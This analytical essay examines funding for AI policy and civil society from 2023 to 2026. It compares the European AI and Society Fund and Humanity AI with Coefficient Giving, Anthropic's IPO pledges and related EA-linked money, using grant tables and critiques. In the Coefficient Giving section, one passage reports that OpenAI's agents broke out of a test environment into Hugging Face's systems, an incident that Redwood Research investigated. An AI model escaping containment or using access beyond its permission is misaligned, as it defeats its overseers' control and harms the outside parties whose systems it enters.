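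The launch document also presents the fund as a counter to "tech giants" that were pouring money into AI and "capturing public narratives". It adds that public authorities were using the technology without enough safeguards, and that if philanthropy failed to act, it would leave the future of AI to "well-funded corporate interests". The new narratives were meant to challenge the technology industry's agenda. The document mentions neither effective altruism nor existential risk, even though the Center for AI Safety's statement had put extinction at the centre of public debate a year earlier.

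The European AI and Society Fund lists an early grant of €205,000 to the AI Now Institute, under New Political Thinking, to bring its expertise on market power and industrial policy to Europe. This grant was more closely connected to the dispute over effective altruism than others, because AI Now had organised the April 2023 brief on general-purpose AI that several leading critics of longtermism supported. But the grant was for studying the power of companies, not the movement's influence.

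The new money did little to reduce the reliance on a few donors. In *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*, the European AI and Society Fund announced a large gift from Luminate. According to the fund's own review, grantees already depended too much on three foundations, one of which was Luminate. Another of the three, the Open Society Foundations, paid for the fund's first fellowships.

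### Fellowships on market power

The European AI and Society Fund's *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024) offered $500,000 in all, with up to $70,000 for each person or team, to investigate how a few companies were gaining control of large AI systems. People almost anywhere in the world could apply, and the fund particularly encouraged those with experience in journalism and investigation. It advertised the fellowships in May 2024, before it launched Breakthrough, and later placed them under New Political Thinking.

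The reasoning was economic. Training a large model takes data, computing power and scarce expertise, and the biggest technology companies own most of these or can buy them. They can also gain influence over a young AI company by taking a minority stake or signing a cloud contract, without a formal merger that competition authorities would have to review. The call cites Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Mistral and Google's with Anthropic as examples. Authorities had opened inquiries into some of these partnerships but could publish only part of what they learned, and the fellows were to supply the missing information. They could also study how AI companies planned to earn back their investments, whether they treated business customers fairly, and whether remedies such as open-source models or public computing would weaken the largest firms.

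The fund's staff shortlisted applications for five outside experts, including people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Ford Foundation, Mozilla and the Bank of England. They chose eight of the 201 applications. The European AI and Society Fund's *FAQ Global Fellowship Programme on AI & Market Power* gives November 2024 as the start date and 14 as the number of fellows. The grants total about $479,000, less than the combined annual base salaries of four Horizon fellows.

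The European AI and Society Fund's *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* describes the fellows' projects. David Gray Widder, a researcher at Cornell Tech, would use past investment records to trace how Google, Microsoft and Amazon invest in AI start-ups and to forecast where they will invest next. The economist Nicolas Eschenbaum would search public software repositories to find out which companies' models developers use. A team in India would examine whether public infrastructure for cloud computing could offer a way out of dependence on a few providers. Two professors of competition law would design a fairer market for the texts and images that companies use to train their models.

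Some projects covered the same technologies as EA-funded research but focused on different questions. Many EA donors fear that AI could help someone design a deadly virus. Jim Thomas, who has followed new technologies for civil society groups for three decades, would instead study which companies are building AI tools for genetic engineering and what they hope to own. Yung Au and Srujana Katta would study sales of general-purpose AI to armed forces, including the Claude models that Anthropic had offered to American intelligence agencies.

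The call and the list of projects mention neither effective altruism nor existential risk. In *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back against tech oligarchy*, Vera Franz, an adviser to foundations who led the creation of the programme, describes it as an investigation of "Big Tech's grip on AI" and names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The programme covered Anthropic as a partner of Google and a supplier to governments, not as a company with EA investors. None of the eight fellows proposed to trace philanthropic money into think tanks and newsrooms, though they could have used the same methods to do so.

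### Briefings for other foundations

The European AI and Society Fund kept its promise to inform other foundations, but none of its known papers from 2023 and 2024 briefed them on effective altruism. Its later series of briefings for funders began with *AI & Social Welfare*, which explains how governments automate decisions about benefits and how donors can support groups that investigate them. The second paper, *Funders' briefing* on digital sovereignty, warns that European companies could copy the habits of American ones.

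At the start of 2025, the fund's director also challenged OpenAI. In *Turning the tide on AI*, Miller (2025) responded to Sam Altman's announcement that the company knew how to build AGI by advising readers to treat such prophecies with caution.

It may have been a sensible choice. A fund that needs €10 million from foundations concerned with democracy or migration can explain Google's power to them in a sentence, whereas the case against longtermism takes much longer to explain. Large companies also had more money and more lobbyists than the EA movement. But the fund had told its partners in June 2023 that officials were likely to mistake one side of civil society for the whole, and it then left those partners to work out the differences themselves. The first detailed guide from a European digital rights group, AlgorithmWatch's position paper, appeared only in September 2025.

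## Money from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic, 2025–2026

In November 2025, two months after AlgorithmWatch published its guide, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote in its newsletter that the new name suited a funder and adviser "working with many donors". Until then it had mostly given away Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) that money from other donors had more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. The team that works with them had grown from two people to ten.

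Bad press may also have contributed to the name change, as Tani's reporting suggests. Berger told Semafor in September 2026 that the name of effective altruism "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", according to the technology news site TNW's article *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). But the old name did not mention effective altruism either, so dropping it cannot have done much to remove that baggage.

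### How much went to AI in 2025

In November 2026 Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said in the article carried by eNCA that global health "gets much more money than AI". Two weeks later Jacob Davis, a critic of the movement, gave a conflicting account in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). He counted about $840 million in grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

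Coefficient Giving's own figures are higher and use different categories. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) publishes a separate count of the money it directs for all its donors.

| Source | What it counts in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobin | All grants by Coefficient Giving | about $840 million |
| | Long-term and existential risk | nearly $490 million |
| | Global health and development | about $150 million |
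| Coefficient Giving | All money it directed, including other donors' | over $1 billion |
| | Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | over $400 million |
| | Technical AI safety | $157 million |
| GiveWell | Global health, from all its donors | $427 million |

Davis used a database that someone outside Coefficient Giving compiles from public grant records. In the online discussion *EA grants database*, a user noted that the database showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages listed later ones. The database's maker replied that this should now be fixed. Public records may also omit some money that Coefficient Giving directs for other donors. Either gap could explain the missing $160 million or more.

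The two figures for health differ mainly because they cover different categories of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) describes work on tuberculosis drugs and malaria nets, as well as campaigns for caged hens, zoning reform in California and Giving What We Can, the movement's pledge organisation. Davis's total includes about $200 million that he assigns to neither health nor existential risk. If most of that went to farm animals, housing and economic growth, his count for the broader category would be about $350 million, close to Coefficient Giving's.

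Subtracting $400 million from $1 billion leaves roughly $600 million for AI, pandemics and other catastrophic risks, assuming Coefficient Giving counted both sums the same way. Berger's letter gives no total for AI, so the public figures only allow an estimate of several hundred million dollars. If three quarters of Davis's $490 million went to AI, Coefficient Giving awarded more to AI in 2025 than in all the years up to 2023 combined.

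Robinson's claim depends on counting more donors. Thousands of people give through GiveWell, and some of the money it directs comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two health totals would count some grants twice. Another online discussion, *Historical EA funding data*, describes the same problem with national fundraising groups that pass donations on to GiveWell. Depending on the overlap, global health received between $427 million and about $577 million from the two organisations in 2025. Catastrophic risks received $490–600 million from Coefficient Giving, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million more, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

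The 2025 totals were nearly equal, so Robinson's "much more" is accurate only for earlier years. In 2024 alone, GiveWell directed $397 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given to AI in its whole history up to 2023.

Health was due to pull ahead again in 2026. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's 2026 recommendations. In July it raised this to $1 billion, about half of what it expected to give away in 2026, and called the increase a "one-off surge". Four months later Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced more than three times as much for the next two years, over half of it for malaria. By the end of November, however, Coefficient Giving had made only $373.4 million of the grants it had committed to for 2026. Berger had warned in March that AI grants might not rise dramatically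 that year, because his staff were spending time starting organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028.

### Research grants and policy grants

Digital rights groups mostly meet EA-linked organisations in policy debates, so the sum spent on policy matters more to them than the total. But Coefficient Giving publishes a figure only for technical research. In 2025 it made over 200 technical research grants worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Berger explained that better AI models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, so the field now lacked money and people more than ideas.

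Subtracting the $157 million from Davis's $490 million leaves about $333 million, which covers pandemic defences and the training of researchers as well as policy. Individual grants are easier to classify. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of the think tanks that had opened in Washington by 2023, got $11.5 million over two years for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The European AI and Society Fund hoped to raise about the same amount for its whole Breakthrough initiative.

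Other grants mix the two kinds of work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists $28.7 million over three years for the non-profit's technical researchers, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this goes to the governance team. A database that assigns the whole grant to 2025 overstates what FAR.AI can spend in a year.

Technical grants can also buy influence. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million, nearly a quarter of its technical grantmaking that year, to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, TNW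 reports. Few digital rights groups could have provided anyone to do this work, and the investigation will probably inform how regulators think about such incidents.

Coefficient Giving also seems to want a larger direct role in policy. It has hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as its first managing director of public policy.

### Anthropic's flotation and the founders' promise

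Reid said Coefficient Giving was spending faster because it expected much more philanthropic money to arrive soon. It could save lives more cheaply before many donors were competing for the same programmes, and charities needed time to grow. Much of the new money may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record value of about $1.5 trillion.

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic plans to dedicate 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Separately, its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the same price. That would leave them with about $28 billion in total.

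Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have also become rich, but most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. When they donate shares, Anthropic adds shares of its own. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company reported these contributions to prospective investors as a non-cash expense. If Anthropic issues new shares to make them, existing shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the business.

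Anthropic has also committed corporate money, with $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside non-profits. This would be about nine times the number of fellows Horizon expected to have placed by the end of 2026, although Horizon's go to Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

### What the pledges could yield

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published the estimate that most people now quote. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff at about $370 billion. If they paid out 10% a year, charities would get $37 billion. Berger uses a similar annual figure, $40 billion, and points out that it is less than a tenth of all American giving.

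That calculation depends on high share prices and on donors giving quickly. Past experience gives little reason to expect the second. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that Anthropic offers its staff.

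The price may also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), people who know the field discussed the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter instinctively thought the chance was "not that low" and guessed at least 10%.

The table applies such assumptions only to the founders' $112 billion, not to the company's fund or the staff's gifts. The last column is based on the purely illustrative assumption that a tenth of the money goes to AI safety and policy.

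| Share price compared with flotation | Part of the pledge handed over | Paid out each year | Grants a year | A tenth for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 10% | $11.2 billion | $1.12 billion |
| Down by half | Half | 5% | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| Down by 80% | Half | 5% | $560 million | $56 million |

In the middle row, the $112 billion shrinks to $56 billion and then to $28 billion held by charities, which give away 5% of it. The amount that goes to AI is less than a third of Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding for existential risk, as counted by Davis. If the founders instead followed Coefficient Giving's 2025 mix and gave half to such risks, every figure in the last column would be five times as high. The founders could therefore transform the funding of AI policy or barely affect it, and the headline figure of $112 billion does little to show which is more likely.

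Even the amount in the worst-case row would matter to digital rights groups, because it is several times what the European AI and Society Fund sought for Breakthrough.

### What staff donors want and how charities are preparing

Outsiders know very little about where Anthropic's staff intend to give. Many early employees came from effective altruism, but most of the company's 5,300 staff joined later, so working there is weak evidence of how someone will give. The few public signs are mixed. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has been in touch with a couple of employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy.

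Donor-advised funds will make the answer harder to find because they publish their grants without saying which account holder chose them. The same practice obscures part of Horizon's funding.

Charities are preparing anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to supply many more handsets at about $15 each. GiveWell is expanding its research capacity and expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026 and several times that later (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

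AI safety has a shortage of organisations to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". EA Funds, which pools smaller donations, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening one for AI with a full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes this as a bet that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". The new fund will support technical safety and AI governance. For now, it will fund work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where AI is involved.

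Rights-based funders found this step the hardest. They were still persuading trustees that AI was relevant to their work, while EA donors were recruiting people to start organisations to receive future funding.

### Money for the movement's own members

Davis thinks this growth mainly benefits effective altruists. He accepts that malaria nets are a good use of money, but argues that the movement has become a "playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group around the technology industry. In his view, conferences, think tanks and fellowships on AI safety let funders "spread money around" a community that selects its own members.

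He also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. He considers it intractable because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe, and not neglected because it has produced a $1.5 trillion company. Much safety research, including the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, has also made AI more capable.

His point about capabilities is serious, and many effective altruists make it too. The argument about neglect is weak. Anthropic's valuation is what investors will pay for a share of its future profits, and it doesn't measure how much the world spends on making AI safe. Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical safety equals about 0.01% of that valuation. AI companies also employ safety researchers, at salaries that Berger admits he cannot match, but critics of those companies are unlikely to want them to be the only employers.

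Berger's best evidence for tractability is MATS, a mentoring scheme formerly called SERI MATS. Coefficient Giving first supported it with $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some students. It now trains cohorts of about 100, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. This shows that money can build a field, but not that the field is making AI safer. A programme that measures its success by how many people join the field also looks rather like what Davis describes.

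Some funders and grantees also have close personal ties. Berger's letter discloses in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. He was right to disclose this, and nothing suggests that she got the job improperly. But nine years after Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, its successor was still making grants to people close to its leaders.

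Davis has not shown that this is unusual, though. Cancer charities mostly pay cancer researchers, and the people who review their grants often trained together. A research field would differ from a safety net by benefiting people outside it. Redwood's investigation was useful to OpenAI and Hugging Face, and may be useful to the public. A conference for current and future fellows to meet each other is harder to defend, and no published figures separate the two kinds of spending.

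The weakest part of Davis's case is the word "increasingly" in his title. He used figures for 2025 and left out the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving had announced for GiveWell's recommendations four months before he wrote. One of the resulting grants, $62.6 million to the Malaria Consortium, pays for more than 16 million nets in Nigeria, enough to protect over 27 million people, hardly any of whom are presumably effective altruists.

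### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Williams (2026), a critic from within AI safety, published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* on the day Anthropic went public. The essay argued that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. It appeared in *AI Frontiers*, the commentary site of the Center for AI Safety, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy, so EA donors evidently do not control everything their grantees publish.

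The financial side of Williams's charge could hold even if no one is greedy. Suppose a charity holds $1 billion in Anthropic shares and gives away 5% a year, or $50 million. If a group it funds gets a law passed that lowers the share price by 20%, the charity loses $200 million, equal to four years of grants. Its trustees may still think the law is worthwhile, but they would have a reason to prefer milder ones, as would every other grantee waiting for money.

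Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, but this addressed only part of the problem because the non-profit's budget still depends on the share price. TNW argues more broadly that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations" and could shrink just when it is most needed. Whether that happens depends on why prices fall. If they fell after a serious accident, funders could afford less scrutiny at a time when the public wanted more. If they fell because progress had stalled, less scrutiny might be enough, as one of Chen's commenters suggested.

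Berger rejects the charge of dependence. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor. Most of what Coefficient Giving has spent so far came from Facebook shares. He thinks philanthropy should build safeguards because governments are slow and "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports him, but it examined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A critical inquiry into Anthropic by a group that expects donations from its founders would be a much harder test.

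Before the flotation, EA money supported a bill that might have hurt its donor's own investment. A grantee's political arm sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Moskovitz still owned his stake in Anthropic, which wanted the bill weakened. But the sums at stake are now much larger, and a ban on superintelligence would cost shareholders far more than a requirement to have a safety plan.

Coefficient Giving has tried another way of separating its investments from its AI grants. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that proceeds from those investments will go to malaria nets. AI safety groups would gain nothing directly from the equity, though a malaria charity would benefit if its price rose.

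Charities could largely remove the conflict by selling donated shares as soon as the rules allow and investing the money elsewhere. This would also protect their grantees from a crash in the share price, but the charities would give up any later rise, which people who expect AI to transform the economy may find hard to do. Selling would not answer Williams's complaint about the movement's willingness to hand the future to AI, since donors can hold that view without owning shares.

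## Pooled funds and narrative programmes, 2025–2026

In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI. They said they would spend $500 million over five years to give people outside the technology industry a say in how AI develops. That is two and a half times the pledge Vice President Harris announced in 2023.

Six of the ten had taken part in that earlier pledge: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. Of the other four, Mellon and Doris Duke are best known for supporting the arts, Lumina works on education, and Siegel Family Endowment works on learning, jobs and infrastructure. MacArthur and Omidyar chair the group, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).

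Humanity AI's members chose five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples of security, which are closer to present harms than to the dangers EA donors worry about. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". The launch statement does not mention effective altruism.

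The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that each member must make grants in at least one of the five areas. A foundation could therefore keep its promise entirely through grants to artists or schools.

### What the $500 million counts

The $500 million includes both the grants that members continue to make themselves, which they call "aligned" if they fit the priorities, and members' payments into a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The launch announcements do not include a breakdown between the two.

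The pooled part of Humanity AI's money appears to be small, judging by one member's figures. Siegel Family Endowment committed $1 million to Humanity AI and said it would continue to make aligned grants, citing more than $10 million it had already awarded as examples. If all ten members had paid in $1 million, the pool would have held $10 million. It had promised over $18 million by May 2026, so some members must have paid more, but that is still a small fraction of Humanity AI's total.

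It is also unclear how much of the money is new. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* refers to "new investments", which could mean bigger budgets or just grants that the foundations had not yet made. A foundation that already spent $10 million a year on AI could pledge $50 million over five years without increasing its spending.

MacArthur's own first aligned grants probably include some extra money. The eight grants it lists total $10 million, about twice its technology programme's annual spending when Reinhardt surveyed it in 2021. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each get $2 million. But $1 million goes to the Pulitzer Center for the AI reporting network that MacArthur was already funding. The $500 million is best read as a promise to keep spending on AI and to increase that spending by an unknown amount.

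### The first pooled grants

Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million in new pooled grants" in May 2026, but it had awarded only $8 million of this, or 1.6% of the five-year total. The other $10 million was for an open call. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 and $3 million for AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society. AI Civics will start by gathering people in public libraries to discuss how their communities want to use and govern AI.

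The ten recipients vary widely. The AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute are among the best-known critics of AI companies, while the Partnership on AI brings those companies together with academics and civil society. The Council on Foreign Relations, an establishment think tank, received as much as Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. Including its pooled grant, the Pulitzer Center has $1.5 million in new funding from Humanity AI and MacArthur. That is more than six times the most it could pay its nine new AI fellows directly.

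The open call followed in September. Beth Goldberg, Humanity AI's first executive director, called it an invitation to "the communities living with AI's consequences" to set the agenda. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The people most affected by AI must define a project's goals and do the work, so research alone does not qualify. A group may try to influence rules on AI, build its own tools or oppose a system it does not want. Examples include workers challenging their employer's surveillance and teachers holding an assembly to write guidelines for schools.

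The call covers education, labour and culture but leaves out democracy and security, the two priorities closest to the work of the Washington think tanks and Horizon fellows. Proposals for national rules on AI are eligible if they concern schools, workplaces or the arts. A group that wanted to scrutinise how governments test the most advanced models would have to seek funding elsewhere.

Humanity AI also excludes training people to use AI tools, which some activists want. In Philea's *From the sidelines to the frontlines* (2025), two staff members of CANVAS, which trains non-violent campaigners, ask foundations to pay for AI literacy and for quick help against surveillance or deepfakes. They report that all the partners they surveyed wanted to understand and use AI better. Humanity AI may reasonably want to avoid paying for training that technology companies are willing to provide, but campaigners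 who don't trust those companies still need to get it from someone else.

### Growth in Europe

The European AI and Society Fund met the €10 million goal it had set in 2024. Miller wrote that it had commitments of €5.5 million by the start of 2025, and the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it reached the full sum in 18 months. Postcode Loterij, a Dutch lottery foundation, gave €1 million. The number of partners rose from 14 in mid-2023 to 18.

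The European AI and Society Fund supported 30 organisations in 2023. In 2025 it supported 60, along with 14 fellows, across 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of the organisations work mainly on social or environmental justice. They include groups of Croatian trade unionists, autistic people, young Muslims and sex workers, who are not normally invited to AI conferences.

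These organisations share little money. Since 2020 the fund has awarded €13.6 million, or about €2.7 million a year. In one recent round it gave 14 existing grantees a total of €1.8 million for two more years, an average of about €64,000 a year each, which might pay for one specialist.

The fund finds far more groups than it can pay, while AI safety donors have a shortage of groups to fund. Its call for projects on holding AI users to account drew 325 applications, and the fund awarded 15 grants worth €2 million in total. About one applicant in 22 succeeded, compared with one in 14 in the fund's first open call.

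The European AI and Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* promises to "break the stranglehold of tech corporations" and take back control of AI's direction. Its three objectives are a stronger community of public interest groups, more money for them, and better cooperation between them and their funders. The fund will continue to give flexible grants to technology and social justice groups, and will add targeted grants in areas where people feel AI's effects most, such as climate, work and social life. The first two objectives follow directly from the fund's 2023 finding that its grantees were underfunded and relied on too few foundations.

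The strategy also calls for money "free from the grip of corporate ties". This is difficult because technology fortunes fund much of the response to technology companies. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, and the Packard and Hewlett foundations got their wealth from Hewlett-Packard. These older fortunes create a weaker conflict of interest than a large stake in Anthropic, but any big endowment probably holds some technology shares.

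### The search for another story

The European fund had planned since 2024 to pay for new stories about AI. It opened its Building Narrative Power programme in July 2026, with €2 million for up to 15 projects. Decisions are due on 14 December and the grants start in February 2027, about two and a half years after the fund announced the idea. In that time, the Tarbell Center planned and launched its much larger programme for newsrooms.

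The European AI and Society Fund explains its reasons in *Shaping the AI debate*, arguing that stories give companies money and power. It begins with two seemingly opposed stories. Elon Musk became a trillionaire while promising to carry consciousness to the stars, and Anthropic's valuation rose sharply while the company warned that its Mythos model could upend economies. In the fund's view, both stories make a few companies look like the only ones able to decide what happens next.

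This is the closest the fund comes to discussing the catastrophic risks that EA donors emphasise, and it treats warnings about them as something a company tells investors. That fairly describes one effect of such warnings, but a warning can raise a company's share price and still be accurate. A public interest narrative that left out serious dangers would look unconvincing after the first serious accident.

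Three beliefs hinder the fund's grantees more directly: that regulation stifles innovation, that AI is "inevitable progress", and that it can "solve" national security. Together with Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab, the fund used interviews, roundtables and a survey to study whether European groups could challenge such ideas. The groups were keen to try but had few people with the skills. They said their greatest obstacle was that they lacked a vision of their own. They had spent years explaining what was wrong with AI, and this had left people fatalistic and apathetic.

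So the fund cannot yet say what the new story is, beyond the principle that the public should have a greater say over how and where Europe adopts AI. It is paying grantees to find out. The European AI and Society Fund's *Call for proposals* names three subjects on which polls suggest that people already have strong feelings, and describes the change it wants on each:

- On data centres, it wants communities to go beyond resisting new sites and help shape how the industry expands.
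- On jobs, it wants to turn general anxiety into demands about the future of work, including people's autonomy and dignity.
- On young people, it wants their own views on school, friendship and careers to count in a debate that is mostly about banning social media.

All three are present harms or near-term changes, so a campaign on them doesn't need to rebut fears of extinction. Judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, rebutting those fears wouldn't help the campaign much.

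The data centre theme is the most awkward, because the fund wants people to have more say but has already decided that engagement is better than resistance. Residents who don't want a data centre next to their village may disagree. Humanity AI's open call is less prescriptive about this, and Goldberg said she wanted to see a better future "with AI or without it".

### How the fund would know whether it worked

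Each grant of up to €150,000 pays an organisation, or a coalition of up to three, to develop ways of talking about one of the three subjects and test them on a particular audience for a particular goal. Grantees also join a learning programme to compare results. According to the European AI and Society Fund's *Building Narrative Power*, the fund wants to learn which stories change minds and prompt action, which methods work in other countries, and what mix of skills a project needs. It sets no target for changing opinions or laws, so it could count learning that most of the messages failed as a success.

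That is sensible for a first attempt, but the design will make it hard to learn much. At most 15 projects will be spread over three subjects, so each subject will have about five, probably in different countries and with different goals. If a campaign in Spain fills a planning meeting and one in Poland does not, the cause could be the message, the organisers or the price of electricity. A survey that randomly assigns people to different messages could isolate the effect of the wording, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines. However, it would measure what people think a few minutes later rather than what makes them act, which is what the fund wants to know.

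The new grants last 20 months at most, and the fund tells applicants not to expect renewal. This timetable also conflicts with the fund's own research, in which groups complained that short grants force them to show quick results when changing people's basic beliefs takes much longer.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, is trying to solve the same problem with help from the other camp. Anthony Aguirre, one of its co-founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. One of the coalition's projects develops campaigns that use messages "proven to move people from concern to action". The European fund says it wants to move people "from opinion to action". Both the coalition and the fund blame a handful of companies for deciding everyone's future, and a voter who heard from both might not notice that they came from different movements.

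### Comparing the sums

The table compares these funds with the best available figures for EA-linked spending. It also includes the Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures are offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make advanced AI safe. Both funders share the EA movement's concern about advanced AI.

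| Money | What the figure counts | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, whole initiative | One fifth of the stated total, including arts and education | $100 million |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | Grants announced in May 2026, without the open call | $8 million |
| European AI and Society Fund | Average of grants since 2020 | €2.7 million |
| Building Narrative Power | €2 million over 20 months | €1.2 million |
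| Coefficient Giving, long-term and existential risk | Davis's count for 2025 | nearly $490 million |
| The same, minus technical AI safety | AI policy, but also pandemics and training | about $333 million |
| Horizon Institute | Average of donations received, 2022–2024 | $10 million |
| Tarbell's pledge to newsrooms | $10 million over about 15 months | $8 million |
| Call on middle powers | One call in 2026 | about $10 million |

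The rows cannot be added up. Humanity AI's total includes its pooled fund, and much of the money for Horizon and Tarbell came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who also gave most of the money in the Coefficient Giving figures. The $100 million is a promise spread evenly over five years, while Davis counted grants already awarded, some of which run for several years. European groups also get money from foundations outside the pooled fund, and Humanity AI's members already funded some AI work before 2025.

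Neither side publishes the share of its money that goes to policy, which is the biggest gap in the figures. If Humanity AI's members divided their money equally among the five priorities, democracy and security would together get $40 million a year. Coefficient Giving would match that by spending 12% of the $333 million on AI policy. Its real share is probably higher, but the two camps' policy spending could be much closer than their totals, at least in the United States.

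A single call for proposals on middle powers is worth about as much as the European fund raised from all its partners in 18 months. The first application should take under an hour, and applicants can expect a final decision within eight weeks. Applicants to the narrative programme wait 15 weeks from the first deadline and must supply two years of accounts if they reach the second round. These checks protect the foundations' money, but they burden groups with one or two staff.

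The largest sums for community groups come from funders outside both sides. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave 163 American non-profits a total of $50 million, five times the value of Humanity AI's open call, having already given away $50 million in a first round (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The recipients provide local services, art and journalism, and can choose any technology or none. The Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others are spending $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for people such as social workers and public defenders. All this funding helps people use AI rather than regulate it, but it reaches many of the organisations that Humanity AI hopes to involve in deciding how AI is governed.

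### Whether to match the money

Rights-based funders cannot outspend donors who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* valued those shares at $48 billion before the company's flotation. By the flotation their value had risen by about $27 billion, which is 54 times Humanity AI's five-year total. Little of that money may ever go to AI policy, but the foundations could not match even a small part of it.

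How much this matters depends on how money turns into influence. If influence works like advertising, the side that spends more gets heard more, and the rights groups will lose. If an official mainly needs one competent person to explain how a rule would affect disabled people, the first expert is far more useful than the tenth, and a small grant may be enough. The European Disability Forum used to rely on digital rights groups for advice on AI. With money from the European AI and Society Fund, it now employs its own full-time AI policy officer, the Forum's director writes in the fund's *About Us*.

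Each description is probably true in some cases. A single expert can point out a mistake in a draft law, but drafting the EU's code of practice took months, which gave a group with ten staff an advantage over a group with one.

A small budget is less of a disadvantage in court. The Spanish foundation Civio spent years trying to see the code of BOSCO, software the government uses to decide who gets a discount on their electricity bill. With support from the European fund, it took the case to the Supreme Court and won, setting a precedent for the transparency of public algorithms in Spain. EA-linked groups have no comparable win against a government's use of AI, and few have tried. But courts can only apply existing law. Litigation did not help anyone shape the rules on frontier models, and the EU's push for deregulation could remove some of the rights such cases rely on.

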